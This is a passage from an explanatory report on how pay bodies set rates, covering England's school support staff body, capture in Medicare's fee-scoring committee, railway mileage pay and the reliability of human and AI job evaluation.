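The second body will cover teaching assistants, administrators and other school support staff in England. Most of them are now on terms that unions and employers negotiated for local government workers in general. According to the UK government's factsheet *School Support Staff Negotiating Body*, the new body will have a statutory remit for pay and conditions and an advisory one for training and career progression. Technology is not on that list, although advice on training could presumably cover AI.

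Ministers planned to establish the School Support Staff Negotiating Body in autumn 2026. The Local Government Association does not expect a pay agreement before 2027–28, according to its *Consultation and call for evidence* (2026). Setting up the body will not in itself replace existing grades, pay scales or progression rules, according to the Department for Education's *What is the School Support Staff Negotiating Body* (2026). The law firm Irwin Mitchell notes in *Consultation launched on School Support Staff Negotiating Body* that the link between pay and roles will be settled only once the body exists and ministers have given it a remit.

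Which jobs the negotiating body covers could matter as much as how it grades them. Academy trusts, which run groups of state schools, often do their payroll at a central office. The Department for Education's *Setting up the School Support Staff Negotiating Body (SSSNB)* (2026) treats coverage of trust employees who work away from schools as a separate question. Software makes it easier to move administrative work from a school to a central office or a contractor, so a payroll officer's job could move outside the body's scope before the body decides how to grade it.

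## Who controls the scale: doctors' fees and railway pay

The negotiating bodies for English care workers and school staff will give seats to employers and unions, which have an interest in every rate. Capture occurs when interested groups steer the decision and get the answer they want even when the evidence points elsewhere. Giving them seats is ordinary representation as long as they argue openly and someone without their interest can turn them down, as the Australian tribunal did in 1989 when it chose its own pay relativities.

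### Why insiders have the advantage

The economist George Stigler wrote the best-known account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries offer politicians votes and money in return for things only a government can give, such as control over prices or over who may enter a trade. Later economists paid more attention to information. An official who cannot measure the cost of a service has to ask its providers, who can choose what to tell her. A manager who overstates a federal employee's duties to win a higher grade has the same advantage over the government's personnel agency.

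Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large ones. Suppose a change in fees gives 1,000 surgeons a total of $10 million a year and costs 50 million other people the same total. Each surgeon gains $10,000 a year, enough to justify paying for membership of a professional society and a trip to a hearing. Each of the others loses 20 cents a year and would probably never hear about the change.

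Neither mechanism proves that a particular body has been captured. Well-represented groups may earn more because their work is harder, and officials may accept most of what insiders recommend because the insiders are right. A convincing test would compare claimants who do the same work but, for reasons unrelated to that work, differ in how closely they are connected to the decision-makers. If those with closer connections consistently get higher prices, expertise is a poor explanation, because better knowledge should lower prices about as often as it raises them.

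### How Medicare scores a doctor's work

Few pay bodies keep records that allow such a test. One exception is the committee that advises Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for the elderly, on doctors' fees. It values services, such as a hip replacement or an office visit, rather than jobs, but its method is close to point-factor job evaluation.

Medicare gives each service a score in relative value units for three things: the doctor's work, the cost of running the practice, and insurance against malpractice claims. It adjusts each score for local costs, adds the three, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

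payment = (work + practice costs + insurance, each adjusted for the area) × conversion factor

In an area with average costs, a doctor would earn $123.99 for a service with 2 units for work, 1.7 for practice costs and 0.1 for insurance, at the 2027 conversion factor of $32.63. If Medicare raised the work score by 10 per cent, the doctor would get another $6.53. Medicare sets the conversion factor to keep total spending within a budget, so a higher score for one service means slightly lower fees for all the others.

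The work scores come mainly from a committee of doctors that the American Medical Association (AMA), the profession's main national body, has convened since 1992. *Industry Input in Policymaking* (Chan and Dickstein 2018) describes how it operates. The societies that represent the specialties performing a service volunteer to propose a score. They usually survey their members, who read a standard description of a patient, compare the service with one that already has a score, and estimate the time, mental effort, technical skill and stress involved. The societies then present the results to the committee, which included 25 specialty representatives when the paper was written. A proposal needs a two-thirds majority. If it fails, a smaller group usually negotiates a lower score with the proposers.

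The committee only advises Medicare, but Medicare has historically accepted about 90 per cent of its recommendations and proposed to accept 88 per cent for 2027. Private insurers often use Medicare's scores as a starting point for their own fees.

The budget is fixed, so a cardiologist loses a little income whenever a dermatologist's procedure gets a higher score. This gives the doctors on the committee a reason to resist one another's claims. That safeguard is weaker when two specialties perform many of the same services, because a higher score for one is then likely to help the other.

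### What a friendly committee is worth

Chan and Dickstein used this overlap to measure how close the committee was to each group of proposers. They compared each specialty's mix of services with every other's. Hand surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons were close, while emergency doctors, who bill under their own set of codes, were distant from nearly everyone. For each proposal, they matched every committee member with the closest of the proposing specialties and averaged the closeness of these matches, a measure they called affiliation.

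Their data covered 4,423 proposals between 1992 and 2013, taken from the database that committee members use to prepare for votes. Specialties with many allies on the committee might also do harder work, so Chan and Dickstein compared proposals considered at the same meeting for services that a similar mix of specialties performed. The remaining variation was mostly in which specialties made the proposal. For example, ear, nose and throat surgeons, lung specialists and chest surgeons all perform bronchoscopies. Which of them presents a proposal can depend on whether a society has the staff to run a survey that season, which has nothing to do with how hard a bronchoscopy is.

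They estimated the effect with this equation:

log of work score = *α* × affiliation + service characteristics + meeting effects + shares of each specialty in the service + error

A one-standard-deviation rise in affiliation increased the work score by about 10 per cent. Moving a proposal from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation would increase it by 17 per cent.

The proposers were not assigned at random, so something else could explain part of the gap. Chan and Dickstein found no sign that specialties waited for friendlier meetings, and the patients who received high-affiliation services were similar to the rest once other factors were held constant. Hidden differences between services would have to matter 3.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. A study of real decisions is unlikely to get much closer to the test for capture than this one, but it ends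 in 2013 and the committee may have changed since.

If every proposal had the same affiliation, about 1.9 per cent of doctors' revenue would move between specialties, or $1.3 billion a year in Medicare payments. Emergency medicine would gain most, at 17 per cent, and infectious disease would lose most, at 5.8 per cent. Critics of the committee have usually wanted more seats for primary care, but Chan and Dickstein calculated that allocating seats by the number of doctors in each specialty would move only about a fifth as much money. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to 4 but gain less than 1 per cent, because many of the specialties that already have seats also provide ordinary office visits.

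### What Medicare gets in return

The study also looked for benefits of using insiders. Some information about a service is hard, meaning that an outsider can verify it, such as how long the service takes. Other information is soft, such as how difficult one operation is compared with another. A committee whose interests are similar to the proposers' can understand and trust soft information more easily, while a committee whose interests differ more gives the proposers a reason to collect hard evidence.

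The data fit the second part of this argument well. When affiliation rose by one standard deviation, each society surveyed about a third fewer doctors. The first part is harder to test because nobody records soft information, so Chan and Dickstein looked at whether private insurers, who can make their own enquiries, copied Medicare's prices. When a committee decision changed a Medicare price by 10 per cent, private prices changed by about 9 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for other Medicare price changes of the same size. Insurers followed decisions from high-affiliation proposals slightly more closely than others, but paid a little less overall, as if they were discounting the bias.

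This is weaker evidence than the 10 per cent estimate. Many of the other Medicare price changes have mechanical causes, such as a shift in where patients live, and insurers have little reason to copy those. Comparing high- and low-affiliation proposals is fairer, and the difference between them is small. Private fees also reflect what insurers are willing to pay, which may not match how much work a doctor does. Chan told Medical Xpress (2018) that an unbiased price may be worse than a biased one if it is very imprecise. That is true in principle, but the study cannot show whether it applies to Medicare.

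The economists Feldman and Dowd doubt that better procedures would be enough. They argue that prices officials build from administrative data to imitate a market will always have problems, even if Medicare fixes the known ones. Their argument resembles Hayek's, but private insurers complicate it because many of them take their prices from the central list.

### Why a procedure keeps its old time

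New equipment often shortens a procedure without changing its score. If an operation took 60 minutes when the committee valued it and now takes 40, a surgeon who used to do eight in an eight-hour day can do twelve and earn 50 per cent more for the same hours. A doctor who spends the day talking to patients cannot speed up in the same way, and because the budget is fixed, part of the surgeon's gain comes out of that doctor's pay.

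Nobody involved has much reason to correct the score. A correction would cut the pay of the specialty that performs the operation, and other specialties may not know that the operation has become faster. When a survey is held, the doctors who answer it know that reporting a shorter time will probably lower the fee. Australian unions with work value claims have the same incentive.

The committee also reviews only 200 to 300 of the more than 11,000 services each year, and some of those are new. At 250 a year, it would need about 45 years to review the whole list once. Since 2006 one of its working groups has searched for services whose scores look wrong, which helps the committee choose what to review but does not let it review many more.

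The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, now openly criticizes this arrangement. In its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS calls the AMA's surveys unreliable because few doctors respond and the surveys' estimates differ from other data where such data exist. In the same document, CMS says several years of data show that the follow-up visits included in Medicare's single fee for surgery are not taking place. The AMA replies that the data are flawed because CMS required only some doctors to report the visits, using a code that earns them nothing. CMS has proposed to pause the reporting to spare doctors the burden, so the dispute could continue without new evidence.

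### A cut without a study

In 2026 CMS made what it called an efficiency adjustment, without waiting for individual reviews. It cut the work scores of most services, nearly 7,000 in all, by 2.5 per cent, along with the recorded time for the procedure itself. It exempted services that doctors bill by time, such as office visits, care management and mental health care, because technology does not shorten an hour of therapy.

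According to Hall Render's *Key Highlights from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), CMS added up the 2021 to 2025 productivity adjustments from the index it uses to track the cost of running a medical practice. Those adjustments reflect productivity in the American economy as a whole. CMS therefore assumed that surgeons, radiologists and pathologists had all improved at the national rate, without measuring whether any of these services had become faster.

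CMS plans to recalculate the cut and apply it again every three years. If the cut were 2.5 per cent each time, four rounds would lower a score by 9.6 per cent. That would still be too little for the operation that went from 60 minutes to 40, and too much for one that still takes an hour. The formula will nearly always be wrong for a single service, but it reaches thousands of services that the committee would not review for decades, and no specialty can delay it by failing to volunteer.

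Doctors' organisations objected strongly. The AMA said the cut was based on an assumption unsupported by new data. It cited a study of 1.7 million operations in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*, which found that operating times rose by 3.1 per cent between 2019 and 2023. This is good evidence against the idea that surgery became 2.5 per cent faster in those years, at least for the 249 types of operation in the study. But the study compared actual operating times with each other, not with Medicare's recorded times, so it doesn't show that the recorded times were right in 2019. A recorded time that was 20 minutes too long in 2019 could still be 18 minutes too long in 2023.

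Other objections concern what technology does to the work. MedPage Today's *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Rule Displeases Doc Groups* (2025) quotes the president of the College of American Pathologists as saying that new technologies "demand more from physicians, not less". This is Panel A's argument about the payroll officer. It may be right for some services and wrong for others, but an across-the-board percentage applies equally to all of them.

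The reactions also matched fairly closely how much money each group stood to lose. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* describes a letter in which 34 medical organisations called the policy flawed. The American College of Physicians, the internists' society, was milder. Its *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Provides Favorable Changes for Primary Care Physicians* (2025) welcomed much of the 2026 rule but said the adjustment needed more work. The society's members bill mostly for visits, which the cut spares.

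Medical groups disagree about what the rule covers. The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) says that CMS agreed to exempt services created and first valued for 2026, but the AMA says that the cut includes brand-new services. An exemption would make sense, because a newly surveyed service has had no time to become faster.

### The 2027 rule and services that use AI

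The 2027 fee schedule, which CMS issued on 4 November 2026, lowers most doctors' fees for a different reason. The conversion factor falls 2.31 per cent, from $33.40 to $32.63 (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026), mostly because a one-year increase of 2.5 per cent that Congress granted for 2026 is ending (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). The next efficiency adjustment is due in 2029 (McDermott+, *Responses to the PFS proposed reg are in*).

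CMS did add another formula. When a doctor bills for an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, CMS will pay 20 per cent less for the cheaper of the two because, it says, their scores count some of the same work twice. In July it had proposed a 50 per cent cut, which the AMA promised to fight, arguing that the committee had already removed the overlap from the scores of the procedures most affected. The final figure looks more like a compromise than the result of a measurement.

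One way AI enters the fee schedule is through software that analyses a scan or laboratory test and produces a result that a doctor or hospital can bill as a separate service. AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) reports that CMS wanted to treat all such analyses alike, whichever kind of test they use. It proposed to let the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set the price of ten of them, all based on laboratory tests. Contractors can set a price without waiting for a survey, which suits software that changes every few months. But two regions may then pay different amounts for the same analysis, and there is no national score to challenge or correct.

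AI can also help a doctor with a service that already has a score, and this could affect far more money. Suppose software halves the time a radiologist needs to read one kind of scan. Until somebody reviews the service, only the efficiency adjustment would reduce its score. At 2.5 per cent every three years, CMS would need 28 cuts to halve the work score, the last of them in 2107. If the committee reviewed the scan, it would face the payroll officer's problem again, because the radiologist might argue that the remaining minutes are the hardest and that she is still responsible for whatever the software misses.

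### A hundred miles for a day's pay

American railways had a similar problem with speed, and it lasted much longer. Train crews earned a day's pay for eight hours or 100 miles, whichever came first, with extra pay for each further mile. Congress made eight hours the standard railway day in 1916. The rule implied a speed of 12.5 miles an hour, roughly what a freight train of the time averaged, including stops for water and waits for other trains.

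Faster trains changed how much the rule was worth. The table compares the original rule with a later version that required 130 miles, on the assumption that each extra mile earns an equal share of a day's pay.

| Average speed | Time to cover 100 miles | Miles in eight hours | Days' pay, 100-mile rule | Days' pay, 130-mile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 mph | 8 hours | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 mph | 2 hours | 400 | 4 | 3.1 |

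Negotiators had tied a day's pay for train crews to a fixed distance, so crews could earn it in less time as locomotives and track improved. At 50 miles an hour, a crew could do so in two hours, though nobody had decided that the work had become four times as valuable.

The rule could reasonably be defended because it gave crews a share of the gains from faster trains. The railways could also recover some of the cost by agreeing to smaller increases in the daily rate. But the result was still unfair among railway workers. Crews who moved wagons around a yard worked by the hour and gained nothing from higher speeds, while crews on long, fast runs could earn several days' pay in one day. Seniority usually decided who got those runs, so the most experienced members of the train crews' unions, a small group in Olson's terms, had the most to lose from any change.

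The unions defended the rule for decades, while the railways complained that they were paying for speed that their own investment had produced. In February 1950, the president appointed an emergency board of outsiders to examine a dispute that had begun the year before. The contents page of the board's report, published online as the National Mediation Board's *PEB 081 Report* (2025), lists the basic day in passenger and through freight service among the disputed issues. The board reported in under four months, but such boards can only make recommendations, and the 100-mile day survived.

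In the same dispute, two unions had asked for a formula tying train crews' pay to locomotive weight, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 109 Report* (2025). Heavier locomotives pull longer trains, so this too would have linked pay to the machine's output.

The distance stayed at 100 miles for about 70 years after the eight-hour law. National agreements began raising it in the mid-1980s, and it reached 108 miles by the late 1980s. It rose again after a national rail strike in 1991, which Congress ended within a day, and reached 130 miles by the mid-1990s. Over an eight-hour day, even 130 miles implied an average speed of only a little over 16 miles an hour.

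Much of the old system remained in the July 1999 pay rates listed by the rail and transport union SMART. One listed rate was $133.74 for the basic day and 99.59 cents for each additional mile. A day's pay therefore equaled the pay for about 134 extra miles, up from 100 in the past. A crew that covered 400 miles in eight hours would still have earned about three days' pay. The daily rate also rose by 8 or 9 cents for every extra 50,000 pounds of locomotive weight.

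The railway rule came mostly from hard bargaining, not capture of a public body, because the railways took part in the negotiations and opposed it. It is better evidence of a different danger, that a group can protect a favourable measure simply by refusing to reopen it. Once AI did most of the processing, a payroll officer paid by the payslip would be in the same position as a crew on a fast train.

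### What protects a pay body

Independent data would have helped in both cases. The railways' timetables recorded how long each run took, but those times alone could not bring about a change that one side could block. In Medicare, CMS has the power to change a score but often lacks a trustworthy time to base it on. Hospitals already record when operations start and finish, and researchers have used those records to study 1.7 million operations. For office work, software logs could show how often a payroll officer corrects the AI's output. Employers hold those logs, so a tribunal would need the right to inspect them, and there would need to be a sensible rule on how far they may be used to monitor staff.

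Outside members can refuse a claim without harming their own profession. Chan and Dickstein's results suggest that moving seats from one group of insiders to another achieves little. People whose interests differ from the claimant's would probably get more and better surveys from the proposers, but find it harder to judge what a survey cannot measure, such as how difficult the work is. British wages councils dealt with this by placing a few independent members among employers and workers. That arrangement keeps the insiders' knowledge available, although the independents may still have to take much of it on trust.

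When a pay body publishes its reasons, outsiders can find patterns that no single decision reveals. A 10 per cent advantage in the committee's votes became visible only across the records of more than 4,000 proposals, including who made them and how many doctors they had surveyed. A body that published its factor scores, the evidence behind them and the proposers' identities would make such checks routine. Insiders can benefit too. At the AMA's request, CMS published the algorithm it uses to calculate practice costs, so doctors can now test it for errors.

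A fixed review date stops anyone from blocking change by doing nothing, as the railway unions could for decades. It works only if the body has enough staff to do the reviews. Since the 1990s, American law has required Medicare to review its relative values at least every five years. The first review, in 1997, covered 1,118 services and the fourth, in 2012, covered 290, although by then the committee was also checking suspect services between reviews.

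A formula like the efficiency adjustment could help a small staff cover more services if it were only a default. CMS could apply the cut to every service and cancel it wherever a specialty produced recorded times showing that the work had not become faster. This would give doctors, who hold the information, a reason to share it. They would submit times only for the services that had not become faster, so CMS would still have to check a random sample of the others, some of which might warrant a much larger cut than 2.5 per cent.

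## Can people or AI models grade jobs consistently

Even a pay body that publishes its reasons and has independent members can grade similar jobs differently, because someone has to judge from a job description how much skill or responsibility the job involves. In the invented example of the payroll officer, the two panels that re-evaluated her job had no stake in the result, yet they put it in different bands. American researchers tested real evaluators in the 1980s, when campaigners wanted to use job evaluation to raise pay for work done mostly by women.

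### Where judgment enters a score

In *Wage-Adjustment Approaches to Overcoming Discrimination*, a chapter of a 1981 review edited by Donald Treiman and Heidi Hartmann, a National Research Council committee warned that bias could enter both when someone writes a job description and when someone scores it. The committee knew of no study that had checked whether job descriptions were accurate.

Some choices that look technical can also affect which jobs score higher. A scheme may measure skill by the schooling a job requires or by the time it takes to learn the job at work. Clerical jobs tended to need more schooling and craft jobs more training at work, so this choice alone could decide whether typists or fitters scored higher. Designers often chose the weights that best predicted existing pay, as the steel companies had done, and so built any underpayment of women's jobs into the scheme.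 Most of the schemes were about 40 years old, and the committee doubted that they could properly measure newer work such as data entry.

Earlier experiments had found that people usually rated the same performance lower when they believed a woman had done it. The committee thought evaluators would probably undervalue mostly female jobs in the same way, but the experiments hadn't tested how people rate jobs. It called for a direct test, with evaluators scoring the same job description under two titles, such as "orderly" and "nurse's aide".

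### The sex of jobholders and the going rate

Rynes, Weber and Milkovich (1988), in *The Effects of Market Survey Rates, Job Evaluation and Job Gender*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Schwab and Grams gave 103 pay professionals a job description that stated how many jobholders were men and how many were women. The proportions did not affect the scores, but the job's current market pay affected them substantially. Schwab and Grams got similar results from students, except that the proportions seemed to affect the score for job complexity.

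Mount and Ellis used paired titles the committee had suggested. About 50 evaluators scored identical descriptions of an orderly and a nurse's aide, and of recreation directors at a YMCA and a YWCA. The jobs with female titles scored slightly higher, but the difference was marginally significant. The evaluators had extensive training on pay discrimination, so they may have taken extra care not to mark those jobs down.

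Rynes and colleagues then tested how pay administrators turn job evaluation scores into pay. They had 406 administrators each set new rates for nine jobs. Half the questionnaires listed jobs held mostly by women and half listed jobs held mostly by men. Matched jobs on the two lists, such as an administrative services manager and a maintenance mechanic, had identical figures. The market rate was 6 per cent above current pay, 6 per cent below it or about the same. The job evaluation points varied in the same way, independently of the market rate.

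The sex of the jobholders had no overall effect on the rates. The market rate had a much stronger effect than the evaluation points, at 0.59 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about a third of the people who received the questionnaire returned it. The questionnaire never mentioned the jobholders' sex, so the test might have missed a bias that appears when evaluators are thinking about it. The evaluators' own sex also seems to matter little. In *Sex bias in job evaluation*, Cooper, Doverspike and colleagues (1987) found that it explained little of how much importance evaluators gave to each of ten factors.

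Together, these experiments suggest that discrimination affects scores mostly because evaluators already know what jobs pay. If the market underpays dental assistants, an evaluator who knows their wage will tend to score the job lower, even if she isn't prejudiced herself. Knowing current pay could also slow a scheme's response to AI, because that pay reflects what the job used to involve. A panel told that the payroll officer is in Band 3 may look for reasons to keep her there. Hiding her current band from the panel would help, although NHS panels would still see it on the national profile they compare her job with.

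### How evaluators who agree can give different grades

Researchers often measure agreement between evaluators with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. Suppose two evaluators, A and B, score six invented jobs using the NHS bands, and B always gives 20 points more than A.

| Job | A's score | A's band | B's score | B's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 2 | 225 | 3 |
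| 2 | 225 | 3 | 245 | 3 |
| 3 | 250 | 3 | 270 | 3 |
| 4 | 265 | 3 | 285 | 4 |
| 5 | 285 | 4 | 305 | 4 |
| 6 | 320 | 4 | 340 | 5 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, yet half the jobs land in different bands. Evaluators also make random errors, and the standard formula for their size is:

typical error = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the spread of scores across all jobs (the standard deviation) and *r* is the correlation between evaluators. If *s* is 80 points and *r* is 0.95, which most researchers would call excellent, the typical error is about 18 points. Band 3 is 55 points wide, so a job that belongs in the middle would get a score outside the band about one time in eight, and a job ten points below the top would do so more than one time in four. Averaging the separate scores of four people would halve the random error, but it would not remove an error they all shared, such as a tendency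 to score jobs in line with their known pay.

In *Job Evaluation as a Determinant of Job Worth*, Madigan (1982) reported a study in which four analysts each evaluated 20 jobs using three methods: a structured questionnaire, a standard three-factor plan and a locally developed plan. The local plan measured best, but Madigan judged even its errors unacceptable and concluded that a job's pay grade would probably vary significantly with the method and the situation. In *Comparable Worth Measurement*, Madigan (1985) reported that scores were highly prone to evaluators' errors even under carefully controlled conditions.

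*Reliability of job evaluation* (1989) had more reassuring results. It compared three schemes, including the one the US government uses for its own jobs, and found all three equally and highly reliable. This is compatible with Madigan's result, because highly reliable scores can still put many jobs on the wrong side of a grade boundary. Madigan's sample was too small to show how often this happens in general, but the result suggests that a pay body should check how often two panels choose the same grade, rather than how closely their scores correlate.

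### AI models that predict grades

Employers can already buy AI tools that grade jobs. *AI enhanced job leveling a step forward for HR professionals* (WTW, 2025) describes a language model that reads job documents and applies WTW's own grading method. The consultancy calls the results accurate and consistent, but it sells the product.

Independent tests are rare, and the most direct evidence also comes from inside the industry. Jalilian, van Weeren and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Job Evaluation with Data Augmentation and Text Classification*, trained models on job records from a global personnel company, most of them for office jobs in grades 9 to 14. Four of the five researchers work for the recruitment company Randstad. Their best model's predictions differed from the recorded grades by less than a fifth of a grade on average. This model, which was not a language model, mainly counted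 words and short phrases. It did better than models that represent the meaning of a whole text, probably because phrases such as "senior" or "8+ years of experience" indicate the grade.

About 30 personnel specialists in Asia, Europe and the United States then tried the system and accepted 90 per cent of its grades. That is a weaker test than having them grade the jobs without seeing the system's answers, because people tend to accept a plausible figure already on the screen. The specialists judged about a quarter of its salary predictions too low, because it had been trained on 2024 pay data. The system also did worse on senior and less standardised roles.

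The model learned to predict the grades that people had already given jobs, and nobody checked whether those grades were right. It also relied on words in adverts, which employers can change. If a payroll officer's advert still asks for "five years' experience" after software has taken over the pay rules, the model will probably give the job its old grade. A manager who wants a higher grade could add "senior" to the title.

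### Right order, wrong level

Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly on other kinds of rating. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of AI judges with people with experience in the relevant occupation. Both rated AI-written answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

The workers found 61.1 per cent of the answers acceptable, while the AI judges accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 per cent. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers more than three points lower than the workers did. All 33 AI set-ups still ordered the answers better than chance, and 25 put at least 60 per cent of pairs in the same order as the workers. The best set-up agreed with the workers on 66 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 64 per cent for a simple word-counting model.

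An AI judge that scores harshly could rank jobs sensibly and still put nearly all of them a band too low. A pay body could correct an overall shift by having the model score benchmark jobs first. When Lyu and Thompson made a similar adjustment, most of the average error disappeared, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because only one worker had rated each answer. They also found that a prompting method that improved one model's ordering of answers made its average scores for tasks and occupations less accurate, so a body that chose its software by how well it ranked jobs could choose the wrong one.

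Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that a language model's ratings follow some of the same patterns as human supervisors' ratings. Supervisors seldom give the lowest marks and put most people in the middle or just above. GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of 500 large American companies and gave about 60 per cent of them the middle mark and none the lowest. It gave only 0.2 per cent of them the lowest mark even when told that this mark was for the worst fifth.

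The model did much better when it had facts to work with. In an earlier experiment, human supervisors had rated workers on a typing task after seeing their results on one page out of ten. Their ratings, out of 100, were almost 10 points higher when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus. Given the same information, the model's ratings did not rise in this way, and its average error was smaller than the supervisors' by about 9 points when no bonus was at stake and 13 points when one was. The model also separated strong job applications from weak ones better when it saw five at a time than when it saw them one at a time.

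Grading a job involves both vague and measurable questions. "How much responsibility?" is as vague as "how good a chief executive?", but "how many errors did the officer correct last month?" has a numerical answer. A pay body might therefore get better results from a model by giving it measurements and several benchmark jobs to compare at once. The model would also have no reason to favour a colleague who wants a raise, but the person who wrote the job description it relies on might.

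Language models can also repeat discrimination in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. The models were more likely to hire women and rated them better qualified, but most offered them less pay. In the worst case, a woman was offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man with the same résumé, even though the prompt told the model to be fair. Across all industries the gap was under 3 cents, and GPT-4 and Gemini did not show the pattern.

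All seven models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment also tested pay for a person, whereas a job evaluator should never see the jobholder's name. Leaving out the name does not help when the job title itself suggests a woman, as "nurse's aide" does, or when a model has learned from decades of low pay that such jobs are worth less.

### A ban in the NHS and a drafting tool in Washington

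In July 2025 the group that maintains the NHS scheme told employers that AI must not decide the band of any job, according to NHS Employers' *The use of digital technology in job evaluation* (2025). It reasoned that software cannot replace the panels that the handbook requires. The group said the ban applied "at this time" and that it would keep exploring the subject. In October 2026, NHS Employers still listed the July 2025 text as its current guidance.

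In its stricter July 2026 position, RCN (2026), the Royal College of Nursing opposes AI in any scoring, banding or decision and accepts it only for minor administrative help, such as checking spelling or managing documents. It argues that a model trained on old results could repeat past decisions that banded nurses too low, and would miss clinical judgement and emotional labour. It also says that staff could not properly challenge a result that nobody can explain, and that the union members on panels would lose their say. It tells its representatives to ask employers for a written statement that no AI assigns scores or bands.

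Some of these arguments also count against human panels, which rely on past results when they match jobs to existing profiles. The claim that AI would miss the complexity of nursing is plausible but needs testing against real panels, which also make mistakes. The union's legal argument is stronger. An NHS employer's defence against equal pay claims depends on having followed the handbook, so an employer that let software choose the band would risk losing that defence even if the band was right.

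In May 2026, the US personnel agency, OPM, launched USA Class, a tool that drafts position descriptions. Kupor (2026) explains in *Hiring is hard* that the government hires for roughly 150,000 jobs a year, and that somebody has to write a position description for each and match it to one of more than 600 standards. A manager now answers questions about the job's duties and the skills it needs, and the tool writes a draft. A specialist then uses the tool to add the classification requirements and finalise the description. Kupor says the tool follows OPM's own standards and that every description and factor level it generates is accurate.

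The two policies hardly conflict on paper, because the NHS bans AI from deciding grades and USA Class only drafts the document from which a specialist sets one, but a federal job's grade depends heavily on that document. If the draft already suggests how much knowledge the job needs, the specialist may simply approve it, as the personnel specialists in the Randstad test approved nine grades out of ten. OPM has much more control over its scheme than any NHS employer, since it writes the standards itself and does not need a union's agreement to each grade. It also has a strong reason to automate, because it has lost a third of its staff.

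OPM trained the tool on thousands of past position descriptions, and many federal standards date from the 1960s, so a draft can follow the standard exactly and still describe the work badly. A commenter on *Hiring is hard*, OPM's Substack version of the announcement, wrote that managers commonly manipulate descriptions to get a particular grade and asked how the tool would prevent it. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it agrees with the Niskanen Center's account of grade inflation. USA Class could make the problem worse if managers learn which answers produce a higher grade, but it could also make manipulation easier to detect if OPM compares the answers that different managers give for similar jobs.

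### Would faster grading shorten the delay?

AI can score a job in seconds, but scoring causes only a small part of the delay in correcting a job's band. An NHS job can stay in the wrong band for about 44 months without anyone missing a deadline, and the two 12-week rounds of scoring take up less than six of those months. If software did both rounds instantly, the delay would still be about 39 months.

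Most of the possible saving is in noticing that the work has changed. Chen, Fang and colleagues showed how software could help with this by reducing 12.1 billion mentions of tasks and requirements in Chinese job adverts to a catalogue of 65,200 standard items. A model has to score each item only once, and the score then applies to every advert containing that item each month, so rescoring the whole market by a new rule costs the same however many adverts there are. The quality of the scores depends on the model. The cheapest of the 14 they tested made errors 50 to 100 per cent larger than the most accurate one.

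A tribunal could use such a system to spot occupations whose tasks were shifting and open a review early. It could not rely on the system to set the grade, because job adverts are an imperfect record of the work, especially when people stay in the same job while it changes. USA Class has a similar gap because managers use it mainly to fill vacancies, so a payroll officer who has been in the same job for ten years gets a new description only if somebody asks what she does now.

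Speed can also do harm if the model has learned from old grades. For decades, Australian tribunals set the pay of care workers with a Certificate III at the fitter's rate. A model trained on those awards would have reproduced that rate, and its high accuracy might have persuaded people that the rate was right. Each quick decision would also have added the mistake to the records used to train the next model.

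The 1981 committee suggested a way to reduce the same problem in ordinary point-factor schemes. Designers who derive weights from existing pay can add the share of women in each job to the equation:

average pay = *a* + *b*₁ × factor 1 + *b*₂ × factor 2 + … + *c* × percentage of women

The weights *b* then show how much each factor adds to pay among jobs with the same share of women. The designers use those weights to score jobs and leave *c* out. The committee stressed that nobody had tried this, and that *c* could also reflect real differences in the work that the factors had missed. The method might correct a simple grading model, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which has no short list of weights to adjust.

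A language model is easier to test than a panel, however. Evaluators who score the same description twice under different titles will notice, which is one reason the experiments of the 1980s were small. A model can score thousands of descriptions afresh with "orderly" changed to "nurse's aide", or with the current pay removed. A pay body could run these tests before using a model and repeat them whenever the supplier changed it. It could also have human panels grade a random sample of the same jobs without seeing the model's results, to find out how often the two chose different bands. If two panels graded each job in the sample, the body would also learn how often people disagree.
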